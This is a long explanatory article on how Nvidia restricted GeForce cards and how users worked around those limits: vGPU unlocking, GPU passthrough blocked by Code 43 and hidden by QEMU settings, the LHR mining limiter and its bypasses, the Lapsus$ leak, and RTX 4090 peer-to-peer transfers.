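By December 2021, Shah's table of chips listed Ampere, the architecture of the RTX 30 cards, as unsupported by vgpu_unlock. The tool's newer documentation described Ampere support as "a work in progress". Tom's Hardware and Notebookcheck had both listed GA102, the Ampere chip in the RTX 3090, as supported in 2021. GA102 met the documented condition because the RTX A6000 also uses it, and the two sites probably relied on that match rather than on a working setup.

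Shah reports that users could create a virtual GPU on an RTX 3090 and assign it to a virtual machine, but the machine crashed as soon as its driver tried to start the virtual GPU. The model check was probably not the obstacle, because host software that still recognized the card as a GeForce should have refused at an earlier stage. The false identity apparently worked on Ampere as it had on Turing, and a later step failed.

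Shah's explanation was SR-IOV, a hardware feature that lets one device appear to the computer as several. Virtuozzo's *Preparing nodes for GPU virtualization* describes how Nvidia's method changed. On older cards, the computer sees a single device, and Nvidia's host software creates the virtual GPUs on top of it. Ampere and later cards can present extra devices, called virtual functions, and the host software builds each virtual GPU on one of these. Nvidia is keeping this design. KVM Forum's *Upstreaming NVIDIA vGPU Support* (2025), a conference talk summary, proposes support in the standard Linux kernel in which every virtual GPU is a virtual function.

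The change matters because a virtual function depends on circuits in the card, which must receive commands from a guest's driver and keep them separate from other guests' commands. An owner can edit the host's software to report 16 virtual functions on a card that offers none, but the card would have no circuits to handle the guests' commands.

Decent evidence suggests that GeForce cards do not offer virtual functions to their owners. When Nvidia began to allow passthrough of GeForce cards in 2021, its FAQ referred customers who wanted virtual functions to Tesla, Quadro and RTX enterprise cards, TechPowerUp reported. A lack of official support may mean only that Nvidia won't help. In the Linux Containers forum thread *SR-IOV on NVIDIA 40x0 or 50x0?*, a user asked whether anyone had SR-IOV working on the two newest GeForce generations. Nobody reported success, and one reply described usable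 SR-IOV on Nvidia hardware as a data-center feature.

### Disabled in firmware or in the chip?

The RTX A6000 offers virtual functions and has the same chip design as the RTX 3090, so the design must include the circuits for them, and Nvidia must have disabled them on the 3090. Shah thought it had "most likely" done so in the VBIOS, the firmware a card uses to start. A participant in the Linux Containers thread remembered hearing that Nvidia had disabled the feature by blowing fuses on the chip during manufacture, but gave no source. If the block is in firmware, Nvidia could remove it with an update, but blown fuses would make it permanent.

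On Nvidia's workstation cards, firmware at least partly controls whether virtual functions are available. Some of these cards offer them only after the owner turns off the display outputs, a requirement that Proxmox's vGPU guide also mentions. Nvidia supplies a utility for this, which displays a warning that it updates the board's firmware. In a 2025 post, *Does mobile version of A5000 support vGPU?*, the owner of a laptop with an RTX A5000 described trying the utility and getting a message that the device did not support the requested mode. The desktop A5000 does support vGPU, so a professional name doesn't guarantee SR-IOV. On the cards that have SR-IOV, a firmware change can turn it on. This doesn't establish whether the RTX 3090 lacks something in hardware or has a lock in its firmware. The person who started the consumer hardware thread asked that question and got no answer.

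A second explanation is the signed firmware on the card's GPU System Processor (GSP). Wang's 2025 draft lists four conditions for vGPU: the card must advertise SR-IOV, the driver must list the model as supported, the GSP firmware must support vGPU, and the setup must succeed. The host must also upload a description of each virtual GPU type to that firmware before it can create one. An owner can edit the list of models, which is part of the host's software, but can't alter the firmware without Nvidia's signature.

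Wang's draft is good evidence of how Nvidia wants vGPU to work in future, but weaker evidence of what caused the crash in 2021. It describes a new driver, using an Ada workstation card as the example, and the software that Ampere users tried in 2021 may have divided the work differently. The draft also doesn't mention any rule in the firmware that rejects GeForce cards. If there is no such rule, the missing virtual functions alone block vGPU on those cards, and the firmware's signature doesn't protect any restriction on them.

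The checks for the Blackwell generation are easier to see, because Nvidia is publishing the code. In June 2026 Wang (2026) posted *add vGPU preludes*, a patch for Nova, a new open-source Linux driver for Nvidia cards. The patched driver first checks the chip's family, then the number of virtual functions the card offers, and then the card's vGPU setting, which it reads from the card's security processor. It prepares for vGPU only if the card offers virtual functions and the setting is on. The family it checks for includes the chips in GeForce RTX 50 cards, so those cards would pass the first check but be excluded by what they report in the other two.

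All three comparisons run on the host, in source code that anyone may change, so an owner could delete them in an afternoon. In a later version of the patch, Wang wrote that the driver needs these facts because the data it prepares for the GSP depends on "SR-IOV and firmware policy". Without the comparisons, the driver would prepare the GSP for virtual functions even when the card has none. In 2021 the driver decided whether a card supported vGPU by checking a number that host software could replace. On Blackwell the driver still checks for support, but vGPU also depends on what the card itself can do.

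The setting in the security processor can't explain why the tool failed on earlier generations. According to Wang's patch series of March 2026, the driver can query the setting on Blackwell and later architectures, but the tool had already stopped working two generations before Blackwell. The code is unfinished. The fifth version of Wang's series, dated July 22, 2026, was still under review, and Nvidia's current documentation lists Nova as a known problem because it prevents the regular vGPU software from starting on Ubuntu 26.04.

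The missing virtual functions are the best explanation for the boundary at Ampere. This explanation fits the change in Nvidia's design, Nvidia's statement about GeForce cards, and a crash that came after the identity check. Signed firmware plausibly keeps owners from turning the functions on, but nobody has shown this for the RTX 3090, and blown fuses would look the same from outside.

### Has anyone got past Ampere since?

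Accounts from 2025 and 2026 contain no exceptions. PolloLoco's guide, which was still receiving patches in September 2025, warns that RTX 30 and 40 cards will not work, and says that anyone who wants vGPU on those generations needs a model that Nvidia has qualified, such as the A5000 or the RTX 6000 Ada. Those models run vGPU without a patch. Ecosyste.ms' *DualCoder/vgpu_unlock issues and pull requests* includes a request for RTX 4090 support, which shows there was some demand for it.

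Several years without a public success is stronger evidence than any one theory about the cause, but it doesn't prove that an unlock is impossible. Interest may have faded partly because users could turn to Microsoft's GPU partitioning, which lets virtual machines on its Hyper-V hypervisor use the host's graphics card. Shah was already recommending it in 2021 for many cards that vGPU did not cover. Someone who only wanted to share a gaming card between two copies of Windows had less reason to spend months on Nvidia's firmware. The boundary at Ampere applies to Nvidia's vGPU software, and other ways of sharing a card can avoid it.

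### The license a guest must borrow

Unlocking a card gave its owner a virtual GPU but no license for it. Johansson's tool changed only the host's software, so the guest's license check still applied.

The administrator first gives the virtual machine a client configuration token, a file that its driver needs to use the license server. When the machine starts, the driver borrows a license from the pool the organization has bought, and it returns the license when the machine shuts down. The administrator can instead tie the license to a person's session, so that the driver borrows it when someone logs in. Customers can use a license server that Nvidia runs instead of hosting their own.

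A guest that can't get a license loses performance in stages over its first day, and CUDA programs slow down after 20 minutes. Nvidia used to be stricter. According to the guide for release 5, an unlicensed virtual GPU was limited to 3 frames per second and a resolution of 1280 × 1024 from startup, and CUDA didn't work. The newer rule disrupts paying customers less when their license server is briefly unreachable, but it also gives anyone without a license 20 minutes of full performance after each start.

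Users circulated a community-made substitute for Nvidia's license server. According to its documentation, the first version worked with vGPU software releases up to 17, while releases 18 and 19 also required a patch to Nvidia's licensing software. This matches a change described in Nvidia's release notes for version 3.5.0 of its own server, which say that virtual machines running vGPU software 18.0 or later can't obtain a license from server version 3.3 or earlier. Nvidia's license files for on-premises servers now also expire, three years after the customer downloads them.

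The notes for version 3.5.1 describe the expiry rule as a security policy enhancement. Nvidia does not mention substitutes, and only the timing suggests that it had them in mind. The change also required paying customers to upgrade their own servers before their guests could move to release 18.

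## How did the passthrough block work, and why was it dropped?

Passthrough depends less on Nvidia's software than vGPU does, because a virtual machine with a whole card to itself can use Nvidia's ordinary driver. But from 2014 to 2021, that driver would usually not start a GeForce card if it detected a virtual machine.

The block took effect only after the driver was installed, and the error message didn't explain why. In July 2016, Steven Bell wanted a Windows 10 guest on a Linux computer to use a GeForce GTX 670. The guest could already use a network card and a USB controller passed through the same way, according to Bell's request for help, which Williamson (2016) answered in *NVIDIA GPU Passthrough to Win10*. Nvidia's driver installed successfully and asked for a restart. After the restart, Windows marked the card with a yellow symbol and showed Code 43, with a note that it had stopped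 the device because of unspecified problems. The screen connected to the card stayed blank.

Code 43 is a general Windows error, so an owner who saw it could reasonably suspect a loose cable, a bad driver or a dying card. The error shown when a GeForce card reached its encoding cap at least mentioned too many sessions.

### How the driver recognized a virtual machine

A program can use an instruction called CPUID to learn about the processor it runs on. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor can supply the answer instead of the processor, and it normally uses part of the answer to identify itself. KVM, the hypervisor built into Linux, returns a short signature that repeats its name, so that the guest operating system knows it can use faster ways of working with KVM.

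Nvidia's driver stopped when it found the same signature. Alex Williamson (2014), a developer at the Linux company Red Hat, reported at the start of June that the latest driver, 337.88, specifically checked for KVM and, if it found KVM, produced error Code 43 in a Windows guest. The driver loaded and worked if the signature was missing or different.

The driver also checked the card's model. Looking Glass' *NVIDIA Driver Error/Device Manager Error Code 43*, a help page for a program that displays a guest's screen on the host, explains that the driver refused only cards missing from Nvidia's list of models supported in virtual machines. In *qemu-kvm feature request to hide hypervisor from guest*, Holer (2016), a Red Hat customer, found that a Tesla K40c worked with KVM visible, while an older Tesla M2090 worked only with KVM hidden. Williamson replied that Red Hat's information from Nvidia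 listed the K40c as supported and didn't cover the M series. So the block affected some expensive server cards as well as GeForce cards.

Linux guests could have the same problem. DeVolder (2017) relayed a Red Hat customer's report that Nvidia's Linux driver would not start a P400, a low-end professional card, inside a virtual machine. The driver reported that it was incompatible with the card, but it ran the card normally once the customer hid KVM's signature.

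### Hiding KVM

The hypervisor supplies the signature, so the simplest remedy was to change what it supplied. Williamson added a setting to QEMU, the program that works with KVM to run virtual machines on Linux, to leave the signature out. QEMU still showed the signature by default. With the signature hidden, KVM ran the guest as before, but the guest lost a few of KVM's own speed improvements because it detected them through the same part of the CPUID answer.

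Williamson's description of the change named Nvidia's driver in its first sentence, which bothered some other QEMU developers. Michael Tokarev thought hiding KVM was "a lost game", since Nvidia would add cleverer checks in its next version. Williamson (2014), in the mailing-list thread *kvm*, answered that Nvidia would then annoy more users and drive them to its competitor AMD. He also argued that the setting had uses unrelated to Nvidia. Testers might want to know whether KVM's special features caused a guest's odd behavior, and cautious users might want to expose less of the hypervisor to the guest. Tokarev replied that he objected only to justifying the change in a way that accepted an arms race. Bandan Das (2014) suggested leaving Nvidia's name out of the description. Paolo Bonzini (2014) agreed with Williamson, added that Nvidia deserved some bad press for starting this, and accepted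 the patch with the name included.

QEMU 2.1 included the setting that summer. Many people manage QEMU through another program, libvirt, and Williamson proposed the same option for it in *Add new 'kvm' domain feature and ability to hide KVM signature*. Hiding KVM then took one line in a virtual machine's configuration file.

### Nvidia's second check

Tokarev was right about the next move. In *nvidia gpu passthrough and code 43 errors*, jude (2015) copied Williamson's passthrough FAQ to the forum of Unraid, an operating system for home servers. According to the FAQ, hiding KVM was enough for drivers 337.88 and 340.52, but with 344.11 the driver also stopped when it found features of Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor.

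A guest on KVM could have these features because KVM can imitate parts of Hyper-V, Microsoft's hypervisor. Windows is designed to run efficiently on Hyper-V, so the imitation makes Windows guests faster. Owners could get past the new check by switching the features off, but they lost the speedup.

Users disagreed about how much turning these features off mattered. One participant in *Hyper-v enlightments on recent NVIDIA drivers?*, a discussion on a passthrough mailing list, scored about 10,300 in the graphics benchmark 3DMark with the features on and about 9,500 with them off, a loss of roughly 8%. The same person found many games unstable without them. On the Unraid forum, jonp noticed little or no difference in ordinary use. Users could instead stay on driver 340.52, but that would become less attractive with every new game and card.

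Williamson removed the dilemma in October 2015 with a second change to QEMU. Hypervisors that offer Hyper-V's features also report a vendor name, and QEMU had always reported Microsoft's. The new patch, also titled *kvm* (Williamson, 2015), let the owner replace that name with any text of up to 12 characters. The stated reason was that Microsoft's documentation describes the field as only for reporting and diagnostics. This time the description didn't mention Nvidia, much as Das had suggested the year before, but Williamson openly recommended the setting to Bell as a remedy for Code 43.

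Williamson's final version is dated October 16, 2015. Libvirt support came later and was less than three weeks old in mid-April 2016, according to Williamson's *Hyper-v enlightments on recent NVIDIA drivers?* (2016). So for at least a year, and longer for people who relied on libvirt, Nvidia's second check meant that owners could use a GeForce card in a guest only by giving up either speed or new drivers.

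With both settings in place, the driver accepted even made-up vendor names. One user on the mailing list recommended "Nvidia43FIX". The check probably looked for particular known names, because a driver that rejected every hypervisor it did not recognize would have rejected that one too. In March 2015, jonp had wondered why Nvidia wasn't using other ways to detect a virtual machine, since several were available.

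As far as users' reports show, Nvidia never added a third check that defeated the two settings. In December 2016 Benjamin Westcott complained of an "ever-evolving 'bug'" that broke each workaround as it came out. Hrdina replied in *Nvidia And the Infamous Code 43* (2016) with the same two remedies, hiding KVM and changing the vendor name. People were still using both in March 2021.

### Changing the driver's surroundings

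Passthrough users who relied on these settings did not modify Nvidia's software, whereas the encoding patch altered a library and the vGPU tool altered the host's kernel module and intercepted its messages. The guest's driver still had a valid signature, and its check worked as Nvidia had written it, but the check received false information about where the driver was running.

That made the bypass easier to maintain. Volunteers had to update the encoding patch for nearly every driver release, while the settings that QEMU gained in 2014 and 2015 worked with new drivers for years. Users also didn't need to know how to read machine code to use those settings. By July 2015, Unraid applied the necessary configuration automatically whenever a user assigned an Nvidia card to a virtual machine, so some owners may never have known about the block.

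The legal position also differed. Someone who only configured a hypervisor to report a different name had arguably not broken Nvidia's older GeForce license, which did not yet ban circumvention. That argument would be harder to make under the newer license.

A business that wanted support from its suppliers still had to buy a card on Nvidia's list, even though a hobbyist could easily do without one. Red Hat employed the developer who wrote the hiding options, yet in February 2016 it refused Holer's request to add the first of them to the standard QEMU package in its commercial version of Linux, saying that neither Red Hat nor Nvidia supported the configuration. Holer pointed out that another of Red Hat's QEMU packages already had the option.

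### Patching the Windows driver

Some other hypervisors had no equivalent setting. A month after Williamson's first change, Bobic (2014) hoped to adapt it for Xen, an older hypervisor common on servers (*Nvidia GeForce Passthrough Without Modifying to Quadro*). A user of the Xen-based system XCP-ng gave up waiting for such a setting and went back to KVM (*Hiding hypervisor from guest to prevent Nvidia Code 43*).

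These users could edit the driver inside the guest. *nvidia-kvm-patcher*, by a programmer called SK1080, changed the Windows kernel module so that it ignored the results of its hypervisor checks. The first script is dated June 29, 2016, and SK1080 had tested it on drivers 361.91 and 368.39. A later version also worked on 372.54. SK1080 was targeting the check for KVM and noted that the edit also disabled the vendor-name check, apparently by accident. The two checks may have shared code.

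The patch worked under several hypervisors because it didn't depend on what the hypervisor reported. Its documentation lists successful tests on KVM, Xen and Microsoft's Hyper-V. *How to use your NVidia Graphics Card in VMware Passthrough mode* (2018) recommended it to people using VMware's server software.

Patching the driver was also much more trouble than changing a configuration setting. Editing the file invalidated Nvidia's signature, so the owner had to put Windows into a mode meant for developers testing their own drivers and sign the file with a homemade certificate. Windows Update would then try to replace the patched driver with an official one. KVM users had little reason to put up with this once the vendor-name setting was available, and the patch's documentation listed the settings as an alternative.

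### Bug, block or unsupported setup?

Nvidia's explanation at the time survives mainly in other people's accounts. In the list that jude copied, Williamson wrote that Nvidia "claims this is an unintentional bug, but has no plans to fix it". A user on Nvidia's developer forum similarly called the problem "known bug, won't fix" in *Code 43 "known bug" with Windows driver under KVM/Qemu*. The user had tried to complain by email and received a form reply that pointed to the forum. Red Hat described the configuration as unsupported, which was true but didn't explain why the driver stopped.

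Few users believed the block was a bug. SK1080 put quotation marks around nearly every part of that explanation, including "accidentally". StorageReview's *NVIDIA Enables Beta Support For Virtualization On GeForce GPUs* said outright that Nvidia had deliberately created the error to separate consumers from business customers.

An earlier incident makes an accident a little more believable. Driver 337.50, from the same series as 337.88, caused Code 43 on PCs with Hyper-V enabled, and Nvidia released a hotfix, 337.61, within the month, as TechPowerUp reported. When Hyper-V is on, even the main copy of Windows runs on top of Microsoft's hypervisor, so a driver that reacted badly to hypervisors could fail on a PC that nobody was using for passthrough. The cause of that fault isn't known, but it shows that Nvidia could break a card this way without meaning to. The risk of more failures on ordinary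 PCs may also explain why Nvidia never adopted a stricter check.

The block is much more likely to have been deliberate than accidental, although Nvidia does not seem to have admitted this. The driver exempted the models on Nvidia's support list. After QEMU's users learned to hide KVM, a new driver reacted to a second sign of virtualization. The problem then lasted almost seven years, even though Nvidia had fixed the Hyper-V fault in weeks.

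A fault from 2025 shows how Nvidia handled a passthrough problem it wanted to solve. Trifonov (2025), in *Bug Bounty*, described GeForce RTX 5090 and RTX PRO 6000 cards that occasionally stopped responding on the servers of CloudRift, a GPU rental company, which offered $1,000 for a fix. Wccftech's *NVIDIA High-End GeForce RTX 5090, RTX PRO 6000 GPUs Getting Bricked* relayed a user's account that Nvidia had reproduced a similar fault and was working on it. Trifonov later noted that Nvidia had acknowledged the problem and that some users considered it fixed from driver 580 on. Comparing this with Nvidia's behavior in 2014 isn't entirely fair to the company, because the 2025 fault also affected an expensive professional card and GeForce passthrough was a supported feature by 2025.

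### The March 2021 reversal

Nvidia began to allow GeForce passthrough with driver 465.89 on March 30, 2021. AleksandarK's TechPowerUp article, *NVIDIA Enables GPU Passthrough for Virtual Machines on Consumer-Grade GeForce GPUs*, reproduces Nvidia's support page. Nvidia called the feature a beta and supported it for Windows 10 guests on Linux hosts. The beta covered desktop cards from the Kepler generation of 2012 onward and laptop chips from Maxwell onward. The computer needed a second GPU for the host.

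Each card could serve only one virtual machine, and SR-IOV, the hardware feature behind newer forms of vGPU, remained unavailable. Passthrough has no way of dividing a card between virtual machines, so it doesn't need a lock to limit each card to one, though one commenter on the article assumed that a hardware or software lock did this.

Zoltán Kővágó tested the change the next day. He installed driver 465.89 in a guest with a GTX 980, removed the false vendor name and the setting that hid KVM, and restarted. Code 43 did not return (Kővágó 2021, *NVIDIA has enabled GPU passthrough beta support for a Windows virtual machine*). The guest ran Windows 8.1, which Nvidia's page did not list, so the driver wasn't enforcing the Windows 10 requirement. An Unraid user reported in NyHoK's thread *Nvidia now officially supports GPU passthrough in VMs* (2021) that passthrough now worked without editing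 the configuration.

This is good evidence that Nvidia had removed the check, or at least stopped it from acting on the signs that used to trigger it. It also shows that the older cards already had the necessary hardware, because a software update made passthrough work openly on a GTX 980 that was more than six years old.

Little changed for people who already used the workarounds. When someone on the mailing list asked what was different, Kozicki (2021) answered that Nvidia had now made a commitment and that users no longer needed to hide KVM. The commitment may have mattered more to these users than saving a line of configuration, because it made Nvidia unlikely to break their machines on purpose with the next driver.

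### Why then?

Nvidia's release announcement, *Outriders Game Ready Driver*, gave two uses for the feature. Linux users could play Windows-only games in a virtual machine, and developers could test Windows and Linux code on one computer. Both were as good reasons to want passthrough in 2014 as in 2021. Nvidia did not explain why it had changed its mind, and the support page did not mention a bug or an earlier block.

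Outsiders speculated about why Nvidia blocked passthrough. StorageReview thought opening some business features to GeForce owners would reduce Nvidia's sales of expensive cards. The user on Nvidia's forum assumed the company wanted to keep cheap cards out of data centers. Both explanations are plausible, but the block was a poor technical barrier to hosting companies, which control their own hypervisors and could change the same settings as any hobbyist. It probably worked better on cautious businesses that wanted a supported setup.

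By 2021 Nvidia had other ways to protect those sales. Its license had banned data-center use of GeForce software since late 2017, and it still reserved vGPU for professional cards and charged for it separately, so Nvidia gave up little by dropping the block. The workarounds had made the block even less valuable, but they can't explain why Nvidia dropped it when it did, since both settings had been available for five years.

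Competition from AMD fits the timing somewhat better. AMD's cards had no such block, but some had a fault that could force the owner to restart the host computer before a virtual machine could use the card again. In the same message that confirmed Nvidia's change, Kővágó mentioned rumors that AMD had fixed this in RDNA 2, its newest generation, and said he expected to buy an AMD card next. Williamson had warned of such lost sales in 2014. But one customer's plans are weak evidence of why Nvidia dropped the block, and passthrough users were a small part of its market.

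### Why Code 43 didn't disappear

Some owners still could not get the new driver to work. Yen (2021) reported to the same mailing list that a Windows 10 guest with a GTX 1050 Ti froze while installing 465.89, then crashed repeatedly after a forced restart. The driver that Windows downloaded automatically worked. In *No more code error 43?*, a user of Qubes, a security-focused operating system built on virtual machines, got Code 43 after installing 465.89 for a Kepler-generation Quadro and restarting.

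Neither case shows that Nvidia had kept the block. Blank Field (2015) explained years earlier, in *vfio help needed (nvidia GTX 750 Ti persistent code 43)*, that when the block isn't the cause, the error means only that the driver failed to start the device. This can happen for many reasons in passthrough, because the host has to release the card cleanly and the card has to start again in a partly simulated machine.

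Users traced the error to quite different faults:

- Williamson (2016), in *Code 43 with Rampage III and GTX660 in Windows 10*, called the error typical for GeForce cards when the guest still had a simulated graphics card attached.
- R-Rizzo, on the Unraid forum, could use a GTX 750 Ti only after moving it out of the motherboard's main slot and putting another graphics card there.
- The person who asked *Can't bind/unbind GPU from nvidia to vfio-pci properly on demand* in 2024 got Code 43 when the host's Nvidia driver had used the card first, but not when the host reserved it for the guest from startup.

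Even Bell's failure in 2016 may have had two causes. Bell had already hidden KVM, and without that setting the guest crashed every time once the driver was installed. But Code 43 remained, and Bell found no Hyper-V features in the configuration that might have triggered the second check. Abernethy (2016) suggested looking at the card's startup firmware, because a GTX 660 had needed an update to work with UEFI, the modern startup system that Bell's guest used.

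The clearest later case comes from *Windows 10 VM*, a thread on Nvidia's forum. The owner of a GTX 650 Ti used driver 472.98, released after the reversal, on a server running TrueNAS Scale, a storage system that uses KVM. The card seemed fine at first, then stopped with Code 43 after 20 or 30 minutes. It later worked in guests under VMware's ESXi and Microsoft's Hyper-V, but not under a newer version of TrueNAS. A leftover check for KVM is an unlikely cause, although it could in principle produce that pattern. The old check stopped the card as the driver started rather than minutes later, and the owner had read that people were successfully using GTX 1070s and newer cards on TrueNAS. The owner suspected that TrueNAS still had trouble with older cards, and bought a Quadro RTX 4000, which worked.

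## Did limits last longer when firmware helped enforce them?

The card played no part in the checks that users got around by patching the encoding library or hiding a hypervisor. In February 2021 Nvidia announced a limit that the card would help enforce, which would hold the new GeForce RTX 3060 to about half its full speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

Miners ran graphics cards around the clock to compute hashes, short fingerprints of data, competing for newly issued coins. A card's earnings depended on its hash rate, the number of hashes it computed per second. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, put earnings at about $15 a day for an RTX 3090, and described miners buying cards by the pallet while shops had few left for gamers. Nvidia offered miners a separate line of cards without display outputs. Wuebbling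 (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, wrote that the RTX 3060's driver would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and slow the card down.

Nvidia said users could not remove the RTX 3060's mining limit. PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* quotes the company describing "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS", which is the card's startup firmware. According to *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021), the mechanism relied on signature checks for both the BIOS and the driver. If someone edited the driver, as others had edited the encoding library, the card should have rejected the edited version.

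Smith and Cutress doubted on the day of the announcement that the limit would last. Miners needed to break only one driver, which would then work on every RTX 3060. Nvidia also couldn't limit the cards it had already sold, because their owners could keep using old drivers. Billy Tallis wrote in the comments under the article that a processor can easily measure whether someone is overclocking it, but Nvidia's driver had to work out what a program was being used for. He compared this to building an antivirus engine.

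### The driver Nvidia released by mistake

The RTX 3060's hashrate limiter first failed because of Nvidia's own mistake. In March 2021 the company gave developers and Windows testers driver 470.05, which lacked part of the limiting code. The card had been on sale for 18 days when TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3060 Hashrate Limiter Defeated* (2021) reported the mistake on March 15. According to Notebookcheck, the driver raised a card's speed from 25 million hashes a second (MH/s) to between 45 and 50.

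Nvidia said the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and took it down, but copies remained available elsewhere. Smith pointed out that the signature checks didn't help because the driver was genuine and had a valid signature. Every earlier RTX 3060 driver had included the limiter, so miners had no older version to go back to. This one had no expiry date, so they could keep it indefinitely.

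Part of the limiter survived, since the driver still checked the width of a card's PCIe link, the connection between the card and the rest of the computer. The driver was also for Windows, and industrial miners mostly used Linux. But a hobbyist with one unrestricted RTX 3060 in an ordinary PC could make about $5 a day in profit.

Nvidia's fix covered only new cards. Driver 466.27 updated the limiter, and cards shipped from mid-May required it, according to release notes quoted in Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again*. That requirement kept the mistaken driver off the new cards. On May 18 Nvidia extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, according to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021). Their boxes were labeled "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR, because earlier copies of the same models ran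 at full speed.

### How mining programs recovered the lost speed

The revised limiter held for about three months. TechPowerUp's *NBMiner Update Restores up to 70% Mining Performance of NVIDIA LHR GPUs* (2021) described a mining program that raised Ethereum speed from 50% to between 68% and 70% of normal on August 15, 2021. By October, a rival program, T-Rex, had matched that speed. Tyson (2021) reported that T-Rex could also use the card's remaining capacity to mine a second coin at the same time, which the limiter, designed around Ethereum, did not prevent.

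On May 8, 2022, NiceHash, a large mining company, released software that restored full speed on every limited model except the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022). Those two had a third version of the limiter. NiceHash recovered 90% of their speed 11 days later, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022).

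| Period | Length | Best public Ethereum speed on a newly bought limited card |
|---|---|---|
| February 25 to March 15, 2021 | 18 days | about 50% |
| March 15 to mid-May 2021 | 2 months | up to 100%, on Windows with the mistaken driver |
| Mid-May to August 15, 2021 | 3 months | about 50% |
| August 15, 2021 to May 8, 2022 | almost 9 months | about 70% |
| May 8 to October 13, 2022 | 5 months | 100% on most models |
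| From October 13, 2022 | | 100%, with no limiter in the driver |

The delay cost miners something even though the limiter eventually failed. Take a card bought in mid-May 2021 and run with the best public software until the full bypass. It lost half its output for 92 days and 30% for the next 266:

(0.5 × 92 + 0.3 × 266) ÷ 358 ≈ 0.35

The owner therefore mined about 35% less Ethereum over the year than the owner of an unrestricted card, ignoring any second coin. A workaround for an encoding cap that arrives a year late still gives a household the whole feature, but a late workaround for a mining limit doesn't restore the income a miner lost while waiting.

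None of the mining programs seems to have required a forged signature. One of them, Kryptex (2022), offered full speed on the same day as NiceHash, and its instructions told users to install Nvidia driver 512.15 and mine with NBMiner. So the change was in the mining program, and its developers had most likely found a way to arrange the work so that the limiter did not recognize it. This would resemble the passthrough workaround, which left Nvidia's code alone and changed what it could detect. NiceHash did not disclose its method, and Club386's *Miners rejoice, gamers despair as NiceHash announces 100% LHR unlock* presumed this was to keep Nvidia from fixing the gap.

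### Withdrawal after the profits had gone

Nvidia removed the limiter only after Ethereum mining had ended. On September 15, 2022, 130 days after the full bypass, a change to Ethereum known as the Merge ended mining of the coin. About four weeks later, users found that driver 522.25 no longer limited their cards. TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) found no mention of this in the release notes. KitGuru's *Nvidia removes Lite Hash Rate limiter with its latest graphics driver* reports that the limiter was also gone from the matching Linux driver.

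PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) describes a test on an RTX 3080 Ti mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller coin with nearly the same algorithm as Ethereum. The card went from 75 to 103 MH/s when the tester replaced an older driver with the new one. The old speed was 73% of the new one, perhaps because the mining program got around part of the limit. Neither speed was profitable, since a card using 300 watts would have needed about 600 MH/s to come close to breaking even. Profits had been shrinking for much of 2022, so even the May bypass came too late for the best earnings.

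TechPowerUp thought Nvidia wanted to clear its stock of RTX 30 cards. PC Gamer's writer replied, more convincingly, that hardly any miners were left to buy them.

Nvidia lifted the limit through a new driver twice, by mistake in March 2021 and deliberately in October 2022, without changing the cards' silicon. Through the handshake, the hardware and firmware could help ensure that a genuine driver was running, but whether to slow the card still depended on code that came with that driver.

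### The Lapsus$ theft

In late February 2022, about ten weeks before the full bypass, the criminal group Lapsus$ claimed to have taken more than a terabyte of Nvidia's data, including source code for drivers and firmware. It first demanded that Nvidia remove the LHR limiter, instead of demanding the usual ransom, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Hackers who stole data from Nvidia demand the chipmaker remove cryptomining limitations* (2022). On March 1 it added a demand that Nvidia make its drivers open source. The group was also trying to sell its own bypass for two RTX 30 chips, according to KitGuru's *Hackers plan to leak Nvidia firmware and code*.

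PC Gamer's *Nvidia hackers leak employee credentials* reported that Nvidia confirmed the breach but refused to remove the limiter, and that Lapsus$ published login details for more than 71,000 accounts. Nvidia had about 20,000 employees, so many of the accounts were probably old or duplicates.

Lapsus$ claimed it had administrator access for a week, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Employee Data Leaked, Hackers Threaten Trade Secrets*. If so, the group had roughly the same access as a well-placed insider. The limiter's source code could show an attacker exactly which signs of mining it checked for, and a signature does not hide them. NiceHash's full bypass came 68 days after the March 1 demand, but nobody has shown that it used stolen material, and independent developers had already recovered part of the speed six months before the theft.

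The group also leaked two certificates that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software. KitGuru's *Cyber attackers leak Nvidia employee credentials* says they expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them. Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* reported that attackers soon used them to make malicious files look genuine.

Windows used these certificates to verify signed files. Separate keys sign the firmware for the card itself, and the accounts of the leak do not mention any of those. Losing a firmware key would have been much worse, because anyone who held it could have signed altered firmware for every card that accepted its signatures. If the matching public key was fixed in the chip, Nvidia could not have replaced it on cards it had already sold.

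### Direct transfers between consumer cards

The other comparison is the limit on peer-to-peer transfer (P2P), where the decision to allow or block transfers stayed in the kernel module. When several cards run or train one AI model, they constantly exchange data. With P2P, one card writes directly into another's memory. Without it, the data has to go through the computer's main memory first.

The first RTX 4090 drivers reported that the card supported P2P, but Nvidia's own test programs failed for owners with two cards. One participant in *Standard nVidia CUDA tests fail with dual RTX 4090 Linux box*, a thread on Nvidia's forum, recalled crashes and wrong results. Nvidia's engineers answered that the 4090 did not support P2P and that future drivers would report this correctly, according to a message quoted in *DDP training on RTX 4090 (ADA, cu118)*. Another owner asked whether anyone who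 wanted to train models now had to buy Quadro cards.

By mid-April 2024, developers at tiny corp, the small company behind the machine-learning software tinygrad, had enabled P2P on the 4090 by changing Nvidia's open-source kernel modules. Their version makes the driver use a transfer mode that Nvidia did not offer on these cards. In this mode, each card makes its memory accessible over PCIe so that the other cards can write to it.

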